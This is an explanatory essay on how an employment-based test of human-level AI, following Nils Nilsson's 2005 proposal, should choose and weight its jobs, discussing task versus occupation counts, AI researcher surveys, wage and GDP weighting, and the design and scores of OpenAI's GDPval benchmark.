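# Which jobs and abilities should an employment-based test of AI cover?

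## Nilsson's employment test and the terms it needs

The employment test measures progress toward human-level artificial intelligence by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nils Nilsson (1933–2019), a Stanford computer scientist and one of the field's founding researchers, proposed it in a 2005 *AI Magazine* article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* The test is one of several attempts to say what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across a wide range of abilities or work.

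Before running an employment test, a tester must settle its scope, meaning the set of jobs, activities or abilities it covers. The scope could be all paid jobs, only the economically important ones, or only those that people do at a computer. It could also include unpaid activities. A system might do very well on one scope and badly on another, so two people who both use Nilsson's test can disagree about the same system.

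### From conversation to jobs

In 2005, the best-known test of machine intelligence was the one Alan Turing described in 1950. A judge holds a conversation with a hidden partner, and a machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from a human. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005), published in the same magazine issue as Nilsson's article, relayed critics' complaints that the test was too behavioral, relied too heavily on language and had no grounding in the physical world. The test is also flawed as an experiment, because a judge who asks poor questions will find no difference between the machine and a human, and the machine will pass. In his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) cited Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford among those who had argued against the test on practical and methodological grounds.

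Nilsson's replacement for the Turing test doesn't require a machine to pass as human. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) contrasts Turing's focus on emulating people with Nilsson's focus on whether a system can do the useful, practical things that people do. A machine that converses well but can't wash dishes might pass Turing's test, but it would fail at dishwashing in Nilsson's. Nilsson's test also gives a number instead of a yes or no, so researchers can use it to track progress.

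### The proposal

Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the core of Nilsson's argument. He starts from the premise that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things that humans can do, including jobs. AI programs pass his test if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He measures progress by the fraction of jobs on a list that machines can do acceptably.

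For the list he turned to America's Job Bank, an online jobs service, and printed a sample of 22 entries. Seven are mostly manual:

- maid and housekeeping cleaner
- roofer's helper
- farm, greenhouse and nursery worker
- dishwasher
- small engine repairer
- engine and other machine assembler
- hand packer and packager

Eight are mostly desk or information work:

- meeting and convention planner
- financial examiner
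- computer programmer
- library assistant
- procurement and sales engineer
- paralegal
- proofreader
- geographer

In the other seven, much of the work is dealing with people face to face:

- receptionist
- home health aide
- lodging manager
- tour guide and escort
- security guard
- retail salesperson
- marriage and family counselor

The grouping is for convenience; Nilsson's own list doesn't separate the jobs into groups. Three years later, in a Stanford lecture titled *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) showed the same 22 jobs and said the full list had more than 1,500. The sample is therefore under 1.5 percent of the full list.

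Foresight Institute points out that some of these jobs take years of training, while others are open to almost anyone on the first day. But training time is a poor guide to what will be hard for a machine. A housekeeping cleaner needs little schooling but must find their way around strangers' rooms, which is also the hard part of the "coffee test" for robots.

Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things." Humans do them collectively, but no single person could do all 22 jobs, let alone 1,500, so the test requires a machine to match a whole workforce. Nilsson set this standard knowingly, because the article also calls for a single system that people could teach to do any of these jobs.

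Hayes and Ford objected instead that human-level AI is the wrong goal, because machines already beat people at many things and airplanes fly without imitating birds. Nilsson replied in 2010 that researchers would keep pursuing it for scientific reasons and for an economic one. As long as people cost more than machines, somebody will want machines that do "what we now pay humans to do." The economic reason also helps explain why he chose jobs as his measure.

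### Nilsson's wording shifts

The proposal refers to the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. In 2010 Nilsson confirmed that he meant all kinds of paid jobs, from unskilled labor to management. In the abstract of the 2005 article, however, human-level AI implies that machines could take over "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay." This second wording has been used more widely. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted it as a pragmatic goal for AGI research because they considered human general intelligence too varied for any fine-grained measure. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) also quoted it in an essay on automation and inequality.

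Counting tasks and counting jobs can rank machines in opposite orders. Suppose each of the 22 sampled jobs consists of ten tasks of equal size. Machine A can do nine of the ten tasks in every job, so it can do 198 of the 220 tasks, or 90 percent, but no complete job. Machine B can do everything in eleven of the jobs and nothing in the other eleven, so it scores 50 percent on either count. A is far ahead and has passed "most" when tasks are counted, but B is ahead and halfway to human level when jobs are counted.

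Most readers know a third phrase, "economically important jobs," through Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he joined pieces of Nilsson's text with ellipses and bracketed words, so that a program passes if it has at least the potential to automate such jobs completely. "Economically important" lets a tester strike jobs off the list, but the quotation gives no rule for choosing them. Geographers, for example, could well be dropped because there are very few of them compared with shop workers, whereas the first wording keeps both jobs on the list and counts them equally.

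Later retellings have cut the test down further. In 2022 Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* described the test as performing "an economically important job" at least as well as the humans who do it. Because this version requires only one job, a sufficiently good bookkeeping program would pass, so the test would not measure generality.

### Muehlhauser's exams and OpenAI's charter

Muehlhauser also tried to make the test practical to run. In his version, someone writes a canonical list of economically important jobs, and the machine takes a vocational exam for each one. His example is the American commercial driver's license, which has a written exam and a driving exam. He thought the employment test was the most demanding of the four definitions of AGI he considered, harder than having a robot earn a university degree, and he leaned toward adopting it. He conceded that it was a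 bit "unfair," since he doubted that any one human could pass a long list of such exams. But he argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime of training for each, and that a real AGI would learn much faster than they do.

The fixed list is an improvement because the tester must state the scope in advance. The exams are less reliable. Ernest Davis warns in an OECD chapter on testing AI that human tests were designed to tell people apart or to judge whether a candidate is fit for something. Such an exam can skip whatever every human candidate can already do. For example, nobody checks whether an applicant for a truck license knows that a child may be behind a ball rolling into the road, though that might be the most important thing to check in a machine.

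OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This sets a higher bar than Nilsson's in one respect, because a system that matched an average paralegal would do the job acceptably but would not outperform humans. The bar is lower in another respect, because "most" leaves room for plenty of work that the systems cannot do. OpenAI also refers to "work" where Nilsson refers to jobs, and someone would have to decide how to divide work into units before counting it.

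| Version | What counts | How much of it | How well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's proposal | Jobs humans ordinarily do | A fraction, up to all | Acceptably |
| Nilsson's abstract | Tasks humans do for pay | Most | No level given |
| Muehlhauser (MIRI) | Economically important jobs on a fixed list | Every job on the list | By vocational exam |
| Wikipedia, 2022 | An economically important job | One | At least as well as humans |
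| OpenAI charter | Economically valuable work | Most | Better than humans |

Work was a test for AGI before Nilsson or OpenAI used it. *AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation organization METR, quotes a 1997 definition that requires systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI has not always described AGI in the same way. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans," without mentioning work, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles shift attention from a future AGI toward the present.

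### One occupation taken apart

So far "job" has covered several different things. The paralegal on Nilsson's list is a convenient case for separating them.

A job, strictly, is one person's position, such as assisting the lawyers at a particular firm. An occupation, such as "paralegal", is a class of similar jobs in an official classification. Nilsson's 22 "jobs" are all occupations. The difference affects scoring because a machine might be able to replace a paralegal who spends the year on immigration forms but be useless to one who sorts evidence for lawsuits. The tester then has to decide whether machines can "do" the occupation.

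A task is one piece of work within an occupation. A paralegal's tasks include drafting contracts, looking up case law, filing court papers and interviewing witnesses. An ability is a general human capacity that many tasks require, such as memory, spatial reasoning or understanding other people. Drafting a contract requires written comprehension and some deductive reasoning. Interviewing a witness requires spoken language and the ability to notice what the witness leaves out. Other occupations can require the same abilities. For example, a marriage counselor also needs to notice what people leave out.

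O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, is the standard reference for jobs and the abilities they require. It lists the tasks in each occupation and rates the abilities involved, including cognitive, physical and sensory ones. The web address that Nilsson gave for his job list in 2008 refers to O*NET job codes, so his test and later research that uses O*NET describe jobs in the same terms.

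Whether a machine could do the paralegal's work (capability) is also a separate question from whether any law firm uses one to do it (adoption). A firm might own capable software and keep its paralegals because its clients or the court's rules insist on a human. METR similarly notes that the effect of AGI on employment across the economy depends on adoption rates and regulatory barriers as well as on how fast the technology advances. Price matters too. AI Impacts (2014) separates a human-level AI that is arbitrarily expensive from one that might replace a worker, and finds it hard to say how long the gap between them would last.

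Employers can also eliminate a job by adopting a machine that cannot do it. When a hotel replaces its receptionist with a check-in kiosk, guests have to carry their own bags and solve their own problems.

For his employment test, Nilsson proposed to "finesse the matter of whether or not human jobs are actually automated," in words that MIRI quotes, and to ask only whether we have the capability to automate them. He chose this partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. He had already considered the separate question of whether intelligent machines would cause unemployment, in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (Nilsson 1984). Measuring capability is sensible because layoffs also depend on wages, law and taste. But it means that employment statistics cannot determine a machine's score, so somebody has to test the machine on the work.

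### What a pass would prove

Nilsson argues in his abstract that a machine with human-level intelligence could do most of the tasks that people do for pay. An employment test needs the converse, that a machine able to do those tasks has human-level intelligence. *Generative AI vs. AGI* makes this inference on Nilsson's behalf and treats an AI that has made humans obsolete in most practical matters as having general human-level intelligence. Nilsson was more careful in 2010, when he wrote that human-level AI implies "(at least)" knowing how to build machines for the jobs we now pay people to do. The "(at least)" allows for a machine that can do the jobs but still lacks human-level intelligence.

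The employment test could fall short because jobs may not need every human ability. A proofreader can work for decades without judging whether a ladder will hold, and a hand packer without writing a paragraph. A long and varied list of jobs covers more abilities, but how many more depends on which jobs are on it. A machine may also do a job without the ability a human would use. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor." Chess machines later beat the best human players, but MIRI noted in 2013 that AGI still looked decades away.

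The other difficulty is that employers don't pay for every human ability. Nilsson opens his proposal by describing jobs as only "among" the things that humans do. No employer pays people to keep a friendship going for forty years, or to work out what they want from their own lives. A machine could do every job in America's Job Bank without anyone having checked whether it could do either.

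## All jobs, and what belongs on the list

An all-jobs test is the broadest test of paid work. It covers every occupation in which somebody earns money in a specified country and year. Each occupation counts equally, however many workers it has, so roofing and dishwashing each count as much as programming. Human level is a score of 100 percent.

People who write such definitions often require a little less than everything. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, used a threshold of more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, defined as all the tasks in O*NET. How much the remaining tenth matters depends on which tasks are in it. A machine that could do 20 of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs would clear 90 percent. If the two it failed were home health aide and marriage counselor, it would have a serious weakness in looking after people,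 and the score would not show it. A tester who accepts less than 100 percent should publish the failures along with the score.

Even if a test covers all jobs, the tester has to decide whom the machine competes against, what to do about jobs that only a human may hold, and which year's jobs to use.

### One machine against a whole workforce

An all-jobs test sets a standard that no single person meets. The post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that such standards are too demanding. It objects to any definition that requires AGI to do whatever any human can do at a computer, because "any human" includes Einstein, and hardly anyone can do what he did. Yet people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes nearly all of them no longer describes what it was meant to define. It also makes human-level AI look further away than it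 is. The post proposes using the average person as the standard and keeping "superintelligence" for systems that match the very best.

One commenter replied that most humans can't do the interesting things humanity does. That is a good reason to care about a machine that matches the best people, but it's no reason to think a less capable machine lacks general intelligence.

The complaint applies only to the breadth of Nilsson's test. The level of skill it requires is modest, because he asked for acceptable work, which an ordinary paralegal or roofer's helper does every day. Some newer definitions require more skill as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system counts as AGI only if it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical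 tasks in each one, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The same system would have to beat a top-tenth paralegal, geographer and proofreader, which is a much higher standard than acceptable work in each job.

Short definitions tend to leave choices like these unstated. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds at least three in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

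Defenders of the breadth can reply that people could learn most jobs, even if nobody has time to learn them all. If an ordinary adult needs a year on average to become acceptable at a job (a morning for dishwashing, several years for financial examination), the 1,500 occupations on Nilsson's full list would take 1,500 years. On this view, people are limited by their lifespan, which has little to do with intelligence. A machine isn't limited in the same way, because its makers can train copies of it in parallel.

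The reply works for most jobs but not all. Many people could not become surgeons or concert pianists no matter how much they trained. Muehlhauser made a similar claim, but only about unusually skilled people. Nobody seems to have measured how many occupations an ordinary adult could learn.

Commenters on the post suggested that the standard should include training. One proposed the median human after a month of practice at each computer task, and another preferred whatever training is appropriate to the task. The second version is more sensible, because a month is more than a hand packer needs and far too little for a paralegal, but it requires the tester to set a training period for each job.

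The comparison is lopsided only when one machine is compared with the whole workforce, and a tester can correct this by changing either side. One way is to compare many machines with many workers. The definition in *Forecasting AI Progress* does this by requiring only that machines can do the tasks "collectively." Under that rule, 1,500 specialized programs could pass together even if each could do only one job. That would be enough for an economist who wants to know how much human work machines could take over.

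The other way is to compare one machine with one person. Once the developers have finished the system, the tester draws an occupation at random, gives the system the training a new hire would get, and checks whether its work becomes acceptable. After enough draws, the tester can estimate what share of occupations the system could learn. This test is harder to run, but it is closer to Nilsson's hope for a single system that people could teach. The 1,500 specialized programs would fail it.

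### Jurors, priests and athletes

Some jobs require a human, however well a machine could do the work. A court will not seat a machine on a jury, and Catholic canon law reserves the priesthood for baptized men. Sprinters compete only against other people, so faster machines don't replace them. If these jobs stay on the list unchanged, no machine can reach 100 percent, and part of the test will measure rules about who may do the work. If the tester drops them, there has to be some limit on which other jobs can be dropped.

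Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts faced this problem in its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that respondents had to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous," such as being accepted as a jury member. The 2019 survey used the same example but told respondents to ignore whole tasks that law or culture restricts to humans.

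The AI Impacts rule keeps jury service on the list and ignores only whether a machine would be accepted as a juror. The machine must still follow weeks of testimony, judge whether a witness is lying and argue the case with eleven other jurors. The 2019 rule removes the whole task, and with it a demanding test of judgment. The AI Impacts rule is better for a test of capability because it removes less.

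It also works well for the priest, who without the requirement of ordination would still have sermons to write, a parish budget to manage and dying people to visit. It works badly for the athlete, because once being human no longer counts, a runner's job is only to cover the distance quickly. Elsewhere in the survey, AI Impacts included a task of this sort, in which a two-legged robot has to beat human runners in a 5-kilometer race through city streets. That is a reasonable test of how well a robot runs, but spectators pay to see what a human body can do. Chess engines have been stronger than the world champion for decades, and people still follow the human championship.

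Customers' preferences are harder to handle than laws because they are so common. Some hotel guests prefer a human receptionist, and many couples would want a human counselor. If every such preference exempted a job, a tester could remove all seven face-to-face jobs from Nilsson's sample, and the test would no longer cover much of what people do for one another.

A blind trial can sometimes show whether customers dislike a machine's work or just prefer a person. Customers deal with the worker by text or telephone without knowing whether it is a machine. If they are satisfied until they learn that it is, the machine did the job and they wanted a person. If they are unhappy before they learn, the machine did the job badly. The method suits a counselor who works by text. It can't be used for a home health aide who lifts a patient out of the bath, or for a priest, because a parishioner at confession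 cares who is listening. The same is true of friendships and other relationships outside work.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asked about the all-jobs scope in two ways, once as "all tasks" and once as "all jobs", and the forecasts were about seventy years apart. Those forecasts are now out of date, but the gap is still the best evidence that the two phrases mean different things to respondents.

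For the October 2023 round, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The team kept the invitation vague about the topic to avoid attracting people with strong views, and paid people to respond. About 15 percent, or 2,778 researchers, responded. Most questions went to a random part of the sample. The question about tasks received 1,714 answers, and the one about occupations received 774.

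The tasks question concerned "high-level machine intelligence," which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called this a very high bar because it covers physical and intellectual tasks and requires both quality and low cost. The occupations question concerned "full automation of labor," which arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions excluded the advantages of simply being human, and respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

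Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the sample received the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities, while the other half did the reverse. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline dates are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50 percent. They are not the middle respondent's answer, though writers often call them medians.

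| Survey round | Respondents | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap first appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 round, and it persisted into the next decade with a much larger sample. It is odd because an occupation seems to be made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents should therefore expect machines to be able to do all jobs no later than all tasks, but they put all jobs decades later.

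Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they point out that the two sets of questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before respondents estimated when all occupations would be automated, they had to give estimates for four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and for one they named themselves as likely to be among the last. In a longer 2024 draft of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues added two possibilities. Respondents might have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks," or they might have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

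The physical explanation fits poorly with what respondents wrote. When they named occupations that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare practitioners, managers and artists came next. If respondents had been thinking of physical work, roofers and plumbers should have been near the top. Many respondents seem to have picked work close to their own.

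Part of the gap could also come from the statistics. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that fitting and averaging the curves both require judgment calls. The 2116 date is also far beyond the 50-year horizon that half the sample usually saw, so it depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. But the far end of the curve can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears at the near end. The averaged forecast gave a 10 percent chance of all tasks by 2027 and of all occupations by 2037, which were 4 and 14 years away at the time. The 50 percent dates were 24 and 93 years away. At both levels, all occupations were between three and a half and four times as far off as all tasks.

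The order of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Someone who has just picked one of the hardest jobs to automate and put a date on it can't sensibly give an earlier date for all jobs. The people asked about tasks weren't prompted to think of the hardest case first. If so, the later date, for jobs, is more considered, though not necessarily more accurate. Respondents may also have felt that a job is more than its tasks, since a paralegal has to notice which task needs doing next and answer for the result. The survey can't separate these explanations, but AI Impacts could do so by asking the tasks group to name and date the hardest task first.

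AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. The title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, indicates that the forecast dates moved earlier again. Other recent forecasts leave out physical work, so they don't cover all jobs. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecaster expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI that met its own definition. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if that happens, 2050 as the likely year. These groups differ from the AI Impacts sample and from each other, so their dates do not show how far opinion has moved since 2023.

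### Would a tractor have passed?

Critics of work-based definitions like to point to farming. Laid out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a machine has human-level intelligence if it can do most of the work people do for a living.
2. There was a time when most of that work was farm work.
3. Farm machinery can do most farm work.
4. Then, by the standard of that time, farm machinery has human-level intelligence.

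The conclusion is absurd, so if the second and third steps are true, the definition must be wrong. *AGI Defined*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, applies a version of this argument to the definition in OpenAI's charter. If someone had written that definition in the early 1900s, when agriculture made up 70 percent of work globally, the internal combustion engine would have met it.

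*AGI Defined* gives no source for the 70 percent figure. According to the US Department of Agriculture, agriculture employed 41 percent of the American workforce in 1900 and under 2 percent in 2000, so farm work was already a minority of American work before tractors became common. The objection works only with an earlier date or a poorer country, but such examples are easy to find.

Step 3 is weaker. A tractor pulls a plow, but a farmer drives it, decides when to sow and notices that a cow is ill. OpenAI's definition requires "highly autonomous" systems and AI Impacts specifies "unaided machines," and an engine is neither. *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* (Weber, 2021) describes even today's combines, which harvest the grain for breakfast cereal, as only semi-autonomous. The objection therefore needs machinery that runs the farm alone. Such machinery would be far more impressive than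 a tractor, but it might still be useless for anything except farming, so the objection holds in this form.

The tractor objection succeeds only against definitions that use the word "most," and only if the tester counts workers. A country where seven people in ten farm also has midwives, blacksmiths, schoolteachers and judges. On an all-jobs list where each occupation counts once, farming takes up a few lines, and a perfect farming machine scores a few percent. Nilsson's fraction of jobs is therefore less vulnerable to this objection than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work."

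Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, makes a different argument that does count against covering all jobs. When machines take over some work, that work loses its value, and people find other things to do, such as management consulting or rheumatology, that a medieval farmer could barely have imagined. Togelius adds that a language model sent to the distant past, with a computer and a large battery, would be of little economic use because it could not milk cows or bring in the harvest. He concludes that an economic definition of AGI is relative to a particular time and culture. He also finds it preposterous that any technology could be better than people at work they invent in response to that same technology.

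### Which year's list

As Nilsson recognized, jobs disappear. Makers of buggy whips lost their trade because cars replaced carriages, not because machines could make better whips.

New jobs also appear quickly. *New Frontiers*, by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles and estimated that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. A tester using a 1940 list in 2018 would have missed the job titles of most workers. Those jobs didn't necessarily require new abilities, because a new title can describe either a new specialty within an old trade or a new kind of work.

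One response is to freeze the list at a date. The 2019 survey did so by comparing machines with the median worker of 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a system to handle 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every occupation its definition covers, which is stricter than requiring it to handle 90 percent of 2025's jobs. The human standard is how well people performed in 2025, so the bar doesn't rise as workers use AI to get better at their jobs, but it is unclear from the definition whether occupations invented after 2025 belong on the list.

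Freezing the list also makes questions easier to answer. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people how much of their current work AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half the staff of the AI company Anthropic expected it to do at least 80 percent, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Because the question was about current work, neither group had to guess what jobs will exist in 2030. But a frozen list ages, and a tester who keeps it long enough will be testing AI on obsolete jobs.

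A tester could instead use whatever jobs exist on the day of the test. This keeps the test relevant, but it can hide progress. If jobs are weighted by their number of workers, the imaginary machine that runs a farm alone scores 41 percent on the American list for 1900 but under 2 percent on the list for 2000, although the machine is the same. Work that machines take over makes up less of later lists, so scores on current lists could stay flat for a century while machines took over one kind of work after another.

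Another possibility is to wait for the economy to adjust and then measure machines' share of the value of all work. This deals with the tractor problem, since farm machinery accounts for a small part of a modern economy. But it can understate what an AI does. If an AI did all desk work for almost nothing and people spent their money on nurses and builders, its share of the value might be tiny, even though it did what a large part of the workforce used to do.

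A second problem with waiting is that people may keep working at jobs that machines do better. Foresight Institute cites the economic law of comparative advantage, under which two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Say a machine can draft 100 contracts or give 10 haircuts in an hour, and a person can manage one of either. The machine gives up 10 contracts for each haircut, while the person gives up only one, so the person should cut hair, though the law doesn't guarantee them a living wage for it. A human barber in that economy is therefore no evidence that machines can't cut hair. Counting the work that machines end up doing thus brings prices and adoption back into the test.

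For a test of capability, the frozen list is the best of these if the tester prints the list's date beside the score and issues a new list every few years. Using the old and new lists together for a while would show how much of any change in the score comes from the machines and how much from the list.

Jobs that appear after a freeze are also useful for testing whether a system can learn new work. A tester could collect the occupations that have emerged since 2025, give a system the training a new hire gets, and see how many it can learn. Its developers could not have prepared it for those jobs specifically. Togelius's argument from history draws on machines that did one kind of thing and could not take up the new work that people moved into. The argument would not apply to a system that learned the new occupations as readily as people do.

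## Economically important jobs and how importance is weighted

The United States has about four million home health and personal care aides and fewer than two thousand geographers, but an all-jobs test counts both occupations equally. Many people who use work to measure AI would rather count only the jobs that matter to the economy, or at least give them more weight. MIRI's "economically important jobs" and the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter are both attempts to do this, but neither phrase comes with a way to measure importance.

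### Four meanings of "important"

The simplest measure of a job's importance is how many people do it. This measure suits someone who wants to know how many workers a machine could replace. In the United States, home health aides, shop assistants and fast-food workers rank near the top, and surgeons rank far lower.

A second measure is the wage bill, or total pay in an occupation. The United States has more than twice as many fast-food workers as software developers, but the developers earn roughly twice as much in total. Developers would count for less than fast-food workers in a test weighted by number of workers, but for more in one weighted by wage bill.

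Importance can also mean a large contribution to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. An industry's contribution is its sales minus what it buys from other industries, so it includes profits and rents as well as wages. Real estate makes up more than a tenth of US GDP with a small workforce because most of its contribution is rent, including the rent homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. GDP is also broken down by industry, not by occupation. An accountant may work for a hospital, a bank or a car factory, so the tester has to decide which industry accountants belong to.

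Finally, a job can be important because other work depends on it. Agriculture contributes only about 1 percent of US GDP, but workers in every other industry need food. When the pandemic closed much of the country in March 2020, a federal agency published a list of essential workers that included farm workers, truck drivers and power plant operators, many of whom earned low or middling pay.

Occupations are hard to weight by how much other work depends on them. A tester could estimate how much other work would stop if everyone in an occupation stopped, but the estimates overlap. If all work would stop without farmers, and also without power workers, then each group accounts for 100 percent of the economy. The measure can identify jobs that belong on a list, but it can't produce shares that add up to 100 percent.

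### An economy of 100 workers

An invented economy with five occupations shows how much the choice of weights can matter.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Wage bill | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners | 30 | $30,000 | $900,000 | 15% |
| Care aides | 25 | $32,000 | $800,000 | 13% |
| Drivers | 20 | $45,000 | $900,000 | 15% |
| Programmers | 15 | $130,000 | $1,950,000 | 32% |
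| Lawyers | 10 | $150,000 | $1,500,000 | 25% |
| Total | 100 | | $6,050,000 | 100% |

Suppose a system can do all the work of the programmers and lawyers, and nothing else. It covers two of the five occupations, or 40 percent, and 25 percent of the 100 workers. But the programmers and lawyers earn $3.45 million of the $6.05 million wage bill, so the system covers 57 percent of wages. If human level means doing "most" work, the system reaches it when work is measured by wages, but not when it is measured by number of occupations or workers.

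A rival system that can clean, care and drive but can't program or practice law gets the opposite results, covering 60 percent of occupations, 75 percent of workers and 43 percent of wages. The makers of both systems could truthfully claim that theirs does most of the work in this economy, depending on which measure they used.

Weighting jobs by GDP requires information the table doesn't contain, such as employers' profits. If the company that employs the drivers makes a profit of $2 million and no other employer makes any, GDP is $8.05 million. Programming and law are then only 43 percent of the economy, and the system that passed when jobs were weighted by wages fails. Weighting jobs by how much other work depends on them changes the ranking again. The care aides earn 13 percent of wages, but if they all stopped work and ten programmers had to stay home with elderly parents, the lost work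 would be worth $2.1 million, or 35 percent of total wages.

Another drawback of wage weights is that a system's score can change when pay changes, even if the system does not. If the government set a minimum salary of $50,000, cleaners, aides and drivers would earn more, and the programming-and-law system's share of wages would drop from 57 percent to 48 percent. It would then no longer count as doing "most" work. If competition from the system instead halved the pay of programmers and lawyers, its share would drop from 57 percent to 40 percent. A tester who uses wage weights should therefore freeze the wages along with the list of jobs.

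### How OpenAI chose the occupations for GDPval

The best-known real test of this kind is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they selected its occupations:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024.
2. They assigned each occupation to the sector where most of its workers are, and calculated its wage bill from figures covering 831 occupations.
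3. They kept only the occupations that are mainly digital, with a threshold of 60 percent of the work.
4. From each sector they took the five remaining occupations with the largest wage bills.

This gave 44 occupations, one short of 45 because retail supplied only four.

The rule uses GDP to choose sectors and wages to choose occupations within them, which has some strange effects. Agriculture and electricity supply fall below the 5 percent threshold, so the list can't include people who grow food or supply power. Real estate is well above the threshold because of rent, and it gets five places. One goes to concierges, a small occupation with modest pay. The sixth-ranked occupation in professional services would be left out even if its total wages were many times larger than the concierges'.

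None of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample is among GDPval's 44, although software developers and purchasing agents are similar to two of them. GDPval includes lawyers, for example, but not the paralegals in Nilsson's sample.

GDPval covers 44 occupations, about 5 percent of all occupations. Workers in these jobs earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of total US wages, which are more than $10 trillion. Even a perfect score on GDPval would not be enough to show that a system can do most economically valuable work.

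### GDPval's tasks and grading

OpenAI hired professionals with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the professional's finished work. An accountant might have to produce a profit-and-loss report for a music tour, and a concierge might have to write a travel itinerary. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the longest take several weeks. Other experts reviewed each task five times on average, and the task's writer revised it in response.

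The full set has 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI published five per occupation, or 220 in all, and the headline scores come from those 220.

To grade a model, an expert in the occupation reads the request and files, then ranks unlabeled deliverables, one from a person and at least one from a model. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. In the 2025 evaluation, each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 judgments per model. According to the paper, the blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

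This is a better test than the kind of vocational exam Muehlhauser suggested, because graders judge a finished piece of work. But experts often disagree about what good work is. Two human graders reached the same verdict 71 percent of the time. OpenAI's automated grader, which it offers as a cheaper substitute, agreed with the humans 66 percent of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues also note that GDPval has no physical tasks and none that require communication between people, extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or personally identifiable information. Each request is complete, and the model gets one attempt at a deliverable and cannot ask questions. In a real job, finding out what the client wants can take much of the effort. When the researchers removed some of the context from the requests, the model they tested did worse.

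For a lawyer, these exclusions remove client interviews, negotiations and court hearings, and leave written work such as memos. GDPval selects occupations by their total wages but tests only part of the work those wages pay for. A score on the lawyers' tasks therefore does not measure the share of lawyers' pay that a system could earn.

### What the scores mean

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the 2025 evaluation. Graders judged 47.6 percent of its deliverables to be as good as the human expert's or better. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 percent on the same measure, followed by GPT-5.4 at 83.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

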